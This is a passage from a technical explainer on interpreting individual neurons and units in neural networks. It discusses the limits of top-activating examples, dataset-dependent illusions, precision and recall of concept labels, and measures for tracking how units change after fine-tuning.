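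Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE, which splits units into subunits, on DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. One unit split into two subunits and another into four, each with more uniform top images than the original. The researchers also scored how similar the network's representations of a unit's top 100 images were. Across the layer, this score rose from 36 to 65 out of 100, while image classification accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Three vision-language models then compared grids of top images from different methods, and selected DUNE's in 67% of comparisons, against 43% for the original units. An older method that factorises the matrix of activations scored higher, at 78%, but reproduced the original activations poorly.

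Earlier methods differ in what they cluster and how. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) uses the same entry-by-entry product for neurons in language models, but merges examples step by step into a hierarchy. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) clusters a neuron's 100 top images by their position in the network's activation space and calculates a new direction for each cluster. In its tests, neuron 35 gave two directions, each with a consistent set of top images, and neuron 16 gave one. *NeuronScope* (2026) passes segments of text that activate a neuron to a separate embedding model and clusters them by meaning. It illustrates this with a single neuron in a Llama model. Clusters based on meaning may reflect differences in the text that have no effect on the neuron, whereas contribution lists include only what goes into the neuron's sum.

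A unit whose top-activating inputs form more than one cluster isn't necessarily polysemantic. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes polysemantic neurons, which might respond to dice and poetry, from "faceted" ones, such as a cutlery neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons. It calls the distinction subjective, because nobody has defined what counts as a shared meaning. In hierarchical clustering, the number of clusters also depends on the distance at which merging stops, so counts from before and after fine-tuning are comparable only if that distance is kept fixed.

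A list of top-activating inputs that mixes several concepts can still be meaningful, because clustering the inputs replaces one claim about the unit with several narrower ones. But clustering can recover only concepts that appear in the probe dataset and activate the unit strongly enough for their inputs to make the list.

### One neuron on four datasets

Even a list with a clear common property may reflect the dataset as much as the unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the top-activating inputs for the same neurons in four collections of text: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other pieces of text from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. They used BERT, a transformer language model from 2018, without fine-tuning. They represented each sentence by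 the final layer's output at a marker token that stands for the whole sentence, and treated each of the 768 numbers in that output vector as a neuron.

On the Quora data, the top sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering data, they were sentences that began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940 or talks about a football stadium in 2006. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Each list suggests a clear but different name for the neuron.

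To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had people look for patterns in groups of ten sentences. A pattern could be a topic, a phrase or a feature of form, such as sentence length. Some groups contained the top-activating sentences for one of 25 randomly chosen neurons or one of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of the 768 entries. Another 29 groups contained random sentences. Two annotators judged each group, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

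Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron groups but only 14% of the random groups, so they were not seeing patterns everywhere. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and neurons averaged about 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four datasets. Random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, produced patterns about as often as single neurons did, at 82%. A coherent list of top-activating inputs is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is a natural unit of meaning.

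Bolukbasi and colleagues give a mainly geometric explanation. Each sentence is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a neuron's activation measures how far the point lies in one direction. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the points furthest in any direction are likely to be neighbours and to resemble one another. The four datasets also occupy mostly separate regions, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The furthest Quora sentences in the direction of neuron 221 come from a cluster of questions about songs, and the furthest Wikipedia sentences come from a cluster of dated events, but the direction need not represent either topic.

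The researchers checked the first part of this explanation by comparing distances. The distances among a neuron's top sentences overlapped more with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours when the neuron had a recognisable pattern than when it didn't. The overlap score averaged 0.026 for groups with a pattern and 0.010 for groups without one. This difference supports the explanation, but both scores are low, so it doesn't show that closeness accounts for everything people saw. Unusual sentences were another possible cause. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others accounted for 48% of all top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. The illusion persisted when the researchers removed these outliers. Annotators' habits also played a part, since the most generous annotator found almost three times as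 many patterns per direction as the strictest.

Some neurons had a meaning that held across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five equal groups, from lowest to highest, and counted how often common words occurred in each. Within a single dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed this pattern in all four datasets, but chance would produce almost none. The words that showed it most often included "can", "is" and "she". A list of ten sentences is unlikely to reveal a link to such common words, because the sentences also share a more noticeable topic.

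Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that neurons tied to one next token may escape the illusion. They identify such a neuron by its outgoing weights, with the score

$$s_i = \max_{t\in\mathcal{V}} \langle \mathbf{w}^i_{\text{out}}, \mathbf{e}^t\rangle$$

where $\mathbf{w}^i_{\text{out}}$ is what neuron *i* adds to the model's internal vector, $\mathbf{e}^t$ is the vector for token *t*, and $\mathcal{V}$ is the vocabulary. A high score means that the neuron strongly promotes one token, such as "as" or "number". This gives it a consistent role whatever the text is about. Neo and colleagues also searched The Pile, a mixture of code, books, academic writing and other text, and found that every set of top prompts they examined came from at least two of its component datasets, and most from four or more.

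The argument is plausible for these neurons' effect on the output, but their inputs can still vary. One "number" neuron responded just before the word "number" in both "debuted at number one" and "passport number". Different attention heads (parts of an attention layer) activated it in each case. Neo and colleagues say only that their approach "may avoid" the illusion. They note that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text, and that they studied only top activations.

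Neuron 221 in BERT appeared to switch from songs to dated events when the probe dataset changed, even though the model's weights had not. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same probe dataset for both models. Even a shared dataset may omit the inputs on which the unit changed, but running both models on several datasets, including general text and the fine-tuning data, makes such an omission less likely.

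### Below the top of the ranking

Top-activating inputs would be enough if they accounted for most of what a unit does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured this by ablating each channel of ResNet-50 and recording the effect on every image in ImageNet's validation set. For unit *k* and an image *x* with the correct label *y*, they define the impact as

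$$I_k(x,y)=\frac{\Delta\text{Acc}_k(x,y)-\Delta L_k(x,y)}{2}$$

$\Delta\text{Acc}_k$ is the accuracy with the unit minus the accuracy without it. $\Delta L_k$ is the same difference for the loss, a measure of error that also reflects how confident the network was. Each is a fraction of the network's total over the dataset. A positive impact means the unit helped with that image.

Top Impact is the share of a unit's total impact that comes from its highest-activating images. If *D* is the whole dataset and $T_\beta$ is the fraction $\beta$ of its images with the highest activations, then

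$$\text{Top Impact}(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{x\in T_\beta}|I_k(x,y)|}{\sum_{x\in D}|I_k(x,y)|}$$

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact. The averages across units were as follows.

| Highest-activating images | Share of dataset | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block of layers | Share of impact, all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
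| 100 | 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The top 100 images account for only about 1.5% of the total impact, and the nine or fifteen images on a typical list account for less than 0.3%. The top 100 do have more than seven times the impact of an average set of 100 images, which is a reason to look at them first.

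These figures don't show that the other 98.5% involves different concepts. Oikarinen and Weng ablate a unit by setting it to zero, which also removes any constant part of its activation. A unit with the same activation on every image would carry no information about any concept, yet its impact would be spread over the whole dataset. The formula also uses absolute values, so small harmful and helpful effects add up instead of cancelling out. To learn whether weaker activations follow the same rule as the strongest ones, researchers need to look at the images that produce them.

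Neuron 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 activates most strongly on images of snow and skiing, but its lower activations are often on dogs and similar animals. Methods that used only the top images described the snow and missed the dogs. Clustering those images would not have helped, because the dogs were further down the ranking. Neuron 140, by contrast, responds to birds across most of its range, although the kind of bird changes.

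Oikarinen and Weng found this by dividing the range between zero and the unit's maximum activation into eight bands of equal width and calculating which kinds of image made up each band. A report should also give the number of images in each band, because the upper bands contain far fewer. Suppose that a unit has 100 images in its upper bands, 90 of them with snow, and 900 in its middle bands, 540 of them with dogs. The remaining 9,000 images have activations near zero. Almost all of the top 20 images would show snow. Ten random images from the upper bands would include about nine with snow, and ten from the middle bands would include about six with dogs, but among all images that clearly activate the unit, dogs outnumber snow by six to one.

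Similar results exist for language. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared a Llama model's activations on texts about different concepts. For a given neuron, each concept produced a roughly bell-shaped distribution of activations, and the distributions overlapped little. If concepts have separate ranges, the one with the highest range will fill the list of top-activating inputs, so even a polysemantic neuron would produce a perfectly consistent list.

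The share of neurons found to respond to unrelated concepts depends on how the activation range is divided. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* splits the range into five parts and finds that about 85% of neurons respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in it, compared with 31% at the top. Some increase is expected because five sets of labels offer more chances for a mismatch than one. The labels for the lowest part were almost always vague combinations such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", which the paper tentatively describes as a side effect of its clustering. The other 15% or so of neurons responded to related concepts throughout the range, so their top-activating inputs were a good guide.

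A description can also cover the whole range directly. Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x)$$

Here $P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that concept $c_i$ is present in image *x*, and the weights $w_i$ make the sum match the unit's activation as closely as possible on all images in a training sample. For neuron 136, the largest weights include 2.78 for "snowmobile" and 2.60 for "ski". On test images, the best version of these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the activations of the ResNet-50 units. Three earlier methods, which concentrate on high activations, scored between 0.09 and 0.19. Even the best version, with up to ten concepts per unit, leaves most of the variation in activation unexplained.

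Splitting units by their top inputs seems to help at lower activations as well. Bağcı and colleagues used a similar test with a single concept per unit, and the average correlation rose from 0.10 for the original DINOv2 units to 0.34 for DUNE's subunits. Once a unit's concepts are separated, a rule learned from the top inputs may also hold at lower activations.

Secondary concepts can make a before-and-after comparison misleading. If fine-tuning weakened neuron 136's response to snow but not its response to dogs, its top-activating images could change from snow to dogs. Someone who saw only the two lists would conclude that the neuron had learned a new concept, although it had responded to dogs all along. Images sampled from the neuron's whole activation range in the base model would show the earlier response to dogs.

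### Activity without the concept

A unit that represents a snowy mountain should be active when a photograph shows one and inactive when it doesn't. A test can check only one of these requirements. Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) provide figures for both in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*. They fine-tuned InceptionV3, a convolutional network, to recognise ten kinds of scene from the SUN2012 dataset, and studied the 64 units of one late layer.

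For each unit, they formed a positive set of images with at least 80% of the unit's maximum activation and a negative set with at most 20%. A program then searched a hierarchy of concepts based on Wikipedia for a label that fitted the positive images and excluded the negative ones. If *P* and *N* are the two sets, $Z_1$ the positive images that fit the label and $Z_2$ the negative images that don't, the score is

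$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|Z_1|+|Z_2|}{|P\cup N|}$$

Unlike a list of top inputs, this procedure includes images that barely activate the unit. It leaves out everything between 20% and 80% of the maximum activation, so it shares the weakness seen with neuron 136.

Sen Sarma and colleagues tested each label on new photographs that they found by searching Google Images for it. They considered a label confirmed if its unit was active on at least 80% of those photographs, and 32 of the 64 units passed. Unit 0, labelled "snowy mountain", had a coverage of 0.986 and was active on 95% of the photographs for its label, but it was also active on 52.6% of the photographs for other labels.

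The paper's text defines this last percentage differently, as the share of the same photographs on which another neuron is active, but its statistical results support the reading given here. In a smaller set of photographs held back for that analysis, each of the 32 units had a median activation on other photographs that was above zero if its percentage was above 50 and exactly zero if it was below, as expected if the percentage counts how often the unit itself is active. Some of the other photographs may also contain snowy mountains, since another unit's label was "snow, mountain", so the true figure could be a little lower.

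The 95% is the unit's recall, the share of images with the concept that activate it. Precision is the share of activating images that contain the concept, and it also depends on how common the concept is. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 photographs show snowy mountains. Unit 0 would be active on 95 of them and on about 473 of the other 900. Its precision would be 95/568, or 17%, so five out of six photographs that activated it would show something else. If half of the photographs showed snowy mountains, its precision would be 64%.

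The 80% rule tests only recall, so a unit that was active on every image would pass it for any label. The "fence" unit comes fairly close to this, as it is active on 98.8% of fence photographs and 77.9% of others. The "crosswalk" unit is much more selective, at 81.3% and 23.4%, although it only just passed.

Some of these labels are more reliable if only strong activations count. Unit 0 had a median activation of 5.99 on photographs of its concept in the held-back set and 0.23 on the others, so a higher threshold would exclude many false alarms. Sen Sarma and colleagues tested this difference statistically for each unit and found significantly higher activations on the concept's photographs for 29 of the 32 units. The exceptions were the units labelled "cars", "plant" and "field". For most units, then, a strong activation is better evidence of the concept than a weak one, but not every activation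 indicates the concept.

A list of top-activating inputs measures precision at a very high threshold. If all nine images in a list show snowy mountains, the unit's strongest activations probably indicate snowy mountains, at least in that dataset. The list doesn't measure recall, because it omits the snowy mountains the unit didn't respond to, and it doesn't measure precision at ordinary activations. Researchers can measure all three by choosing images with and without the concept and recording the unit's activations. If they repeat the test with the same images and thresholds after fine-tuning, they can also tell whether the unit now misses examples of its old concept or also responds to other things.

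### What a statistical guarantee covers

Every probe dataset is a sample, so the best-scoring label may have won partly by luck. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) calculate how large this effect can be. They compare naming a unit to machine learning in reverse, because the search is for a label that matches part of a network rather than a network that matches human labels. This lets them use the theory used to predict how well a trained model will do on new data.

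Let $\text{sim}(f,c)$ be the true agreement between unit *f* and concept *c* over all inputs of the relevant kind, by whatever measure the researcher chooses. The procedure selects the concept $\hat c$ with the highest agreement on the probe dataset, and $c^*$ is the concept with the highest true agreement. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{sim}(f,\hat c)\;\ge\;\text{sim}(f,c^*)-2r$$

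where *r* is a margin of error that shrinks as the dataset grows. When the measure is accuracy, the share of inputs on which unit and concept agree, the margin for *n* inputs and a set *C* of candidate concepts is

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 images, 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence, *r* is about 0.01, so the chosen concept's true accuracy is within about two percentage points of the best available. For precision, *n* includes only inputs that activate the unit. If the unit counts as active on only 250 images, *r* rises to about 0.15, and the chosen concept's precision is guaranteed only to be within 29 points of the best.

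The result requires a finite set of concepts, fixed in advance, and a probe dataset drawn independently and at random from the inputs to which the claim applies. It also assumes that the measure of agreement has already been chosen. One simulation by Yan and colleagues used a rare concept, present in 0.1% of inputs, and a unit active on 5%. The unit's accuracy for this concept is 95% and its recall is 90%, but its precision is only 1.8%. Accuracy settled faster than the other measures as the dataset grew, so a researcher could obtain a tight guarantee for a score that is weak evidence of what the unit's activity means.

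A second guarantee concerns stability. Yan and colleagues draw 100 datasets of the same size from the probe dataset, sampling with replacement. They label the unit using each dataset, then collect the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 of the 100 results. This gives a set of candidate labels instead of a single one. On ResNet-50, *Network Dissection* gave more stable and concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model that links images and text and whose labels included "fostering" and "bibliographic".

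They also derive a lower bound on the probability that the set contains the right concept. The bound requires the right concept to be among the candidates and its true agreement to exceed every other candidate's by some margin $\Delta$. For accuracy, their formulas bound the chance of error in a single run by $2|C|e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$. With 50,000 images and 1,000 concepts, a margin of three percentage points gives a bound of less than one in a million. A margin of one point gives a value above 1, which guarantees nothing. The true agreement of close alternatives such as "dog" and "puppy" could easily differ by that little.

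Both guarantees depend on the second premise, that the probe dataset represents the inputs the network receives. Resampling the Quora questions would only produce more sets of Quora questions, so neuron 221 could be labelled "song meanings" nearly every time, even though the sentences from Wikipedia and the novels contradict that label.

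## How a unit is compared before and after fine-tuning

To tell whether a unit kept or changed its concept, researchers have to choose which unit of the fine-tuned model to compare it with, which inputs to run through both models, and how to measure the difference. They also need to know how much difference to expect when fine-tuning has had no effect on the unit.

### Which unit counts as the same

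The simplest way to match units is by index, such as unit 15 in the base model with unit 15 in the fine-tuned model. This is justified as long as the layer's design stays the same, because fine-tuning continues from the base model's weights.

A unit cannot be matched by index if it has no earlier version, as with those in the new output layer that Girshick and colleagues added before fine-tuning. In *Neural Supervised Domain Adaptation by Augmenting Pre-trained Models with Random Units*, Meftah, Semmar and colleagues (2021) adapted a network from news text to social media posts and placed 200 new units beside the pre-trained ones, which also left the new units without a counterpart in the base model.

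Index matching can also mislead when a layer keeps its information but distributes it differently among its units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* describes an experiment that used a rotation to replace the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them. Undoing the rotation before the next layer would leave every output of the network unchanged, yet the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Someone comparing units by index would think the network had lost most of its concepts. The researchers imposed this rotation, so the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning has the same effect. They suspected, however, that batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations during training, makes it easier for a network to rotate its layers.

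*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) examines a related change in a model that really was fine-tuned. DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, learned to recognise individual animals. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the animal's sex from the activations, and recorded the direction it used. The cosine similarity between the base and fine-tuned models' directions (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular) fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. A new direction doesn't prove that the concept is gone, since fine-tuning may have transformed the whole layer, including the concept's direction. The researchers therefore tested probes from one model on the other, and the probes still worked well in most layers, though less well near the output. If a single unit stops responding to a concept, a probe can likewise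 test whether the layer still contains that information.

Fine-tuning may move a response from one unit to another. To allow for this, researchers match units by correlation, running the same inputs through both models and correlating every unit in one with every unit in the other. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) does this for pairs of transformers, after aligning their activations by token or by image position. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) gives each unit a Maximum Matching Unit score, its highest absolute correlation with any unit in the other model. Because the score ignores the correlation's sign, two units can match perfectly even when the inputs that activate one most activate the other least.

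The best of several thousand correlations may be fairly high by chance. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* corrects for this with the excess correlation, which for neuron *k* compares two maxima:

$$\max_\ell \rho_{k,\ell}-\max_\ell \bar\rho_{k,\ell}$$

Here $\rho_{k,\ell}$ is the correlation with neuron $\ell$ in the other model, and $\bar\rho_{k,\ell}$ is the correlation after a random matrix has mixed that model's neurons. The paper requires an excess above 0.5. If a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8 and its best match in the mixed layer has a correlation of 0.35, the excess is 0.45, so the neuron doesn't qualify.

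*Complete or Sparse* found that units with more selective responses tended to have better matches between separately trained image networks. The same pattern was present but weaker in language models. A poor match may therefore mean that the unit was already hard to interpret before fine-tuning.

Correlations can also show whether matching by index is reasonable. Meftah and colleagues calculated a matrix in which row *j*, column *t* holds the correlation between unit *j* after fine-tuning and unit *t* before it. If the highest value in each row is on the diagonal, matching by index and matching by highest correlation give the same pairs. In their networks, most units after fine-tuning were highly correlated with the same units before it, which supports matching by index there.

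A third approach is to place the units of both models in a shared concept space and look for the nearest neighbour. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, build such a space from top-activating images. Their method, ConceptEvo, starts with a well-trained reference network and lists the ten images that activate each neuron most. It then learns a vector of 30 numbers for each neuron, so that neurons with images in common end up close together and randomly paired neurons end up further apart. Next, it learns a vector $\mathbf{v}_x$ for each image, so that averaging over a neuron's images roughly reproduces the neuron's own vector. A neuron *n* from another network, or from another stage of training, can then be placed at the average of its top images $X_n$:

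$$\mathbf{v}_n=\frac{1}{|X_n|}\sum_{x\in X_n}\mathbf{v}_x$$

Two neurons with the same ten images get the same position, regardless of their index or layer. A polysemantic neuron with five pictures of dogs and five of violins gets a position between the two groups, and its nearest neighbour may be unrelated to both.

An image that isn't on any reference neuron's list has no vector at first. To reduce this problem, Park and colleagues used only a random tenth of ImageNet, about 120,000 images, so that lists were more likely to overlap. They gave the remaining images approximate vectors based on the neurons those images activate most. A concept that is new in the fine-tuned model could still be badly placed, because the reference network may have no neurons for it.

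Park and colleagues tested the space with 260 crowd workers. In each task, workers saw image patches for six neurons and were asked to pick the ones that belonged together. Normally, five of the neurons came from one group in the space and the sixth came from elsewhere. The workers scored 0.90 for groups within the reference network and 0.86 for groups from different networks and stages of training, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect agreement scores 1. ConceptEvo's groups therefore make sense to people, at least for the strongest activations, which were all the workers saw.

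ConceptEvo can also estimate whether a change in a neuron helps the network recognise a particular class. For each image in the class, it calculates whether a small step from the neuron's old activation towards its new one would raise the score for that class. One neuron went from responding to orange circles to responding to hands. By this estimate, the change helped with 92% of the images labelled "bow tie". Most images in that class show a person wearing one.

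In *CAN* (Concept-Aligned Neurons), Li, Jeong and colleagues (2024) compare neurons by named concepts instead. They run the same images through both networks and use CLIP-Dissect to score each neuron against a large vocabulary of concept words. Neurons with similar scores across the vocabulary count as close, even if the networks differ in design or number of neurons. A neuron counts as detecting a concept if its score for that concept is above 0.16, a cut-off taken from an earlier user study.

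Units that are close together in this space aren't always equivalent. Li and colleagues compared a network trained on artificial objects with one trained on natural objects, and found a cluster of neurons from both networks that responded to underwater scenes. The neurons from the first network responded to snorkels and oxygen masks, while those from the second responded to anemone fish and sea slugs.

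Whether to match units by index or by what they respond to depends on what the researcher wants to know. Matching by index shows that unit 15 of the ImageNet network responded to white dogs before fine-tuning and to waterfalls after. But a search through the fine-tuned layer might find another unit that responds to white dogs, in which case the network has kept the concept even though unit 15 has lost it.

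### Two models and two datasets

A comparison involves two models and usually two kinds of data, which gives four possible lists of top-activating inputs for each unit:

| | General data, such as Wikipedia | Fine-tuning data, such as film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A | B |
| Fine-tuned model | C | D |

Comparing A with D changes both the model and the data, because each model runs on the data it was trained on. Meftah and colleagues studied a unit whose top words in news text before fine-tuning included "Koreans" and "Europeans". During fine-tuning, its top words in social media posts included "Titans" and "Patriots". The lists have no words in common, but the unit responded to plural proper nouns in both cases.

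A fair test keeps the probe dataset fixed and compares A with C, or B with D. Comparing A with B shows how much the list changes when only the data changes.

Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) studied this last kind of change in *Deephys*. They trained a small network on handwritten digits in which every digit had its own colour. Neurons 2 and 34 both had pink fives at the top of their lists, so they seemed to detect the same thing. The researchers then reassigned the colours among the digits and ran the new images through the same network. Neuron 2 still responded to the shape of the digit, and its highest activation was 71.3% of its earlier maximum. Neuron 34 responded to the colour, so a different digit was now at the top of its list, with an activation 83.5% of the earlier maximum. Anyone who had labelled neuron 34 "five" would have concluded that it had learned a new concept, although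 no weight had changed.

The activation ratio, which compares these maxima, can also show that a dataset lacks what a unit responds to. Neuron 21, which responded to dark yellow, reached 83.6% of its earlier maximum when the researchers merely reassigned the colours, but only 23.4% when they used new ones. A list of top-activating inputs should include their activations, because even the inputs at the top may activate the unit only weakly.

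Deephys also has a "spurious score", which measures whether a neuron responds most strongly to different classes in the new data. It ranks the classes by the neuron's average activation in each dataset, calculates the rank correlation, and subtracts its absolute value from 1. The absolute value causes a problem when the order of the classes is completely reversed, because the correlation is then −1 and the score is 0, the same as if nothing had changed.

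Rethmeier and colleagues ran their base LSTM on Wikipedia text and on film reviews, and the fine-tuned LSTM on the reviews, with 400,000 tokens for each combination. Meftah and colleagues covered the same three combinations for news and social media. These comparisons can separate the effect of new data from the effect of fine-tuning, but neither group ran the fine-tuned model on the original kind of text (cell C).

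That cell can reveal forgetting. Suppose a unit responds to descriptions of battles and, a little less strongly, to praise. Film reviews contain plenty of praise and few battles, so B and D could both be lists of praise even if fine-tuning had removed the response to battles. Only comparing A with C would show the loss. If instead A and C match but B and D differ, the unit's strongest responses have changed on reviews but not on general text.

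### Four measures of change

With the units matched and the probe dataset fixed, the most direct measure is the overlap between the two lists. If $T_k$ is the set of top-activating inputs before fine-tuning and $T'_k$ the set after it,

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|T_k\cap T'_k|}{k}\qquad\qquad \text{Jaccard index}=\frac{|T_k\cap T'_k|}{|T_k\cup T'_k|}$$

Two lists of ten inputs that share five have an overlap of 0.5 but a Jaccard index of 5/15, or 0.33, so researchers should state which measure they use and what the sets contain. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) calculates the Jaccard index between the sets of neurons associated with an instruction before and after fine-tuning. This measures how similar the two sets of neurons are, not whether any neuron has kept its top-activating inputs.

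Even a small overlap between the two lists is far above chance, since two random lists of 20 from 50,000 inputs would share 0.008 inputs on average. But a small overlap doesn't prove that the unit represents a new concept, because a dog unit's list could change from twenty photographs of dogs to twenty others.

Comparing labels avoids that problem. Researchers label each unit in both models by the same procedure and count how often the labels agree. The journal version of *Network Dissection* compared labels this way and found that somewhat more than half of the units kept theirs. Labels can exaggerate a change, since a unit with nearly equal scores for "dog" and "puppy" may switch between them after a tiny shift. They can also hide a change, because *Network Dissection* sets each unit's threshold relative to its own activations, so a unit whose activations all fell by half would keep its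 label.

*Flash Interpretability* (2025) labels neurons without a probe dataset. It decodes each neuron's weights into the token they favour most, then compares these tokens between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. About three quarters of the neurons kept the same token. Differences in probe data can't affect this figure, but it doesn't show which inputs activate the neurons in practice.

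The Pearson correlation, the usual score for simulated activations, can also compare a unit's activations before fine-tuning, $a(x)$, with those afterwards, $b(x)$, over the whole probe dataset. Written out, with bars for averages, it is

$$r=\frac{\sum_x (a(x)-\bar a)(b(x)-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_x (a(x)-\bar a)^2\;\sum_x (b(x)-\bar b)^2}}$$

Suppose a unit's activations on eight inputs are (0, 0, 0, 0, 8, 9, 10, 11) before fine-tuning and (0, 0, 0, 0, 11, 10, 9, 8) after it. Both averages are 4.75. The numerator is 175.5 and the denominator is 185.5, so the correlation is about 0.95. But the top two inputs change from the seventh and eighth to the fifth and sixth, so the overlap is zero for *k* = 2, though it is complete for *k* = 4. The correlation is high because the same four inputs are active before and after fine-tuning, and the other four are inactive both times. Among the active inputs,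 the order is reversed and the correlation is −1.

The two measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If the unit's activations change from (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10, 11) to (9, 0, 9, 0, 9, 0, 10, 11), the top two inputs stay the same, but the correlation is only 0.56. The unit now responds strongly to three more inputs, which a short list of top inputs would not show.

The correlation *r* doesn't depend on scale. If fine-tuning doubled every activation, *r* would still be 1, even though the unit would have twice the influence on the next layer, given the same outgoing weights. Researchers can report the mean and standard deviation of the activations in both models to show such a change in scale.

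For text, Rethmeier and colleagues compare which tokens a unit prefers. From *TX-Ray*'s record of the most active unit for each token, they take each unit's average activation for each distinct token, then divide by the total so that the weights add up to 1. The Hellinger distance between the distributions before (*p*) and after (*q*) is

$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_t\left(\sqrt{p_t}-\sqrt{q_t}\right)^2}$$

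The Hellinger distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. Suppose a unit's weights are 0.5 for "great", 0.3 for "film" and 0.2 for "war" before fine-tuning, and 0.8 for "great" and 0.2 for "dull" afterwards. The squared differences between the square roots of the weights are 0.035 for "great", 0.3 for "film", 0.2 for "war" and 0.2 for "dull". They add up to 0.735, and the distance is the square root of half of that, about 0.61.

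The calculation treats all tokens as equally different, so replacing "dull" with "boring" counts as much as replacing it with "war". Meaning can also shift when the distance is low. Rethmeier and colleagues describe a neuron with a relatively low distance whose preferred tokens had changed from words about war to words suited to film reviews. They warn against directly comparing the distances of neurons with few preferred tokens to those of neurons with many, because neurons with few tend to have higher distances.

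Each token counts only toward the unit it activates most, so a unit's distribution also depends on the other units. Suppose one unit's activation on "great" is 5 in both models, while another's rises from 4 to 6. The first unit loses "great" from its distribution, although its own response hasn't changed. A unit that is never the most active has an empty distribution, so the distance is undefined. In the fine-tuning comparison, 825 of the 1,500 units had no distribution in at least one of the models. An average distance over the remaining 675 leaves out the units that lost all their tokens, which may be among the most changed.

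### How much change to expect anyway

None of these measures is likely to show perfect agreement, even between nearly identical models, so a claim that fine-tuning changed a unit needs baselines.

Comparing neighbouring checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) shows what value the measure takes when the weights have hardly changed. Rethmeier and colleagues compared epochs 48 and 49 of pre-training, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The average Hellinger distance was 99.92% lower than between epochs 1 and 48, so their measure is much smaller when the model has changed little.

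Neighbouring checkpoints are sometimes less similar than this. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) compared activations across checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model, and found them very similar within each phase of training but substantially different between phases. A baseline that spans one of these transitions would make the effect of fine-tuning look small. Another useful comparison is to continue training the base model on its original data for as many steps as the fine-tuning took. If its units change just as much, additional training alone could explain the difference, without the new task.

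Researchers can check whether a change is repeatable by fine-tuning the same base model twice with different random seeds. The seed determines things such as the order of the training examples and the starting weights of any new layer. Because both runs start from the same model, researchers can still match units by index. If unit 15 became a waterfall detector in one run but kept responding to dogs in the other, the change in the first run would be real, but the task alone would not explain it.

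The number of concept detectors can be stable across training runs even when the individual units are not, so two networks with the same number of dog detectors may detect dogs with different units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* reports similar numbers of concept detectors in networks trained from different random starting weights.

Running two samples of the probe dataset through the same unchanged model shows how much the results depend on the choice of inputs. Labels and token distributions work well for this comparison, but list overlap doesn't, because two separate halves of a dataset share no inputs and their overlap is always zero. Researchers can instead draw samples that partly overlap and compare how the shared inputs rank in each.

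Suppose that 55% of units have the same label before and after fine-tuning. If the base model's labels match for only 90% of units between two samples of the probe dataset, then unstable labels could account for up to about 10 of the 45 percentage points of disagreement. The true figure is probably smaller, because the main comparison uses the same inputs for both models and an unusual image can affect both in the same way. If two fine-tuning runs produce the same label for only 60% of units, many of the individual changes depend on the seed, and a second run would give a quite different list of changed units.

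## Whether units keep their concepts after fine-tuning

Two early studies followed individual units through fine-tuning, one in an image network and one in a network that labels words. Both found that many units kept their earlier responses. The image researchers thought this helped the network learn its new task, while the language researchers thought it also caused mistakes.

### From objects to scenes and back

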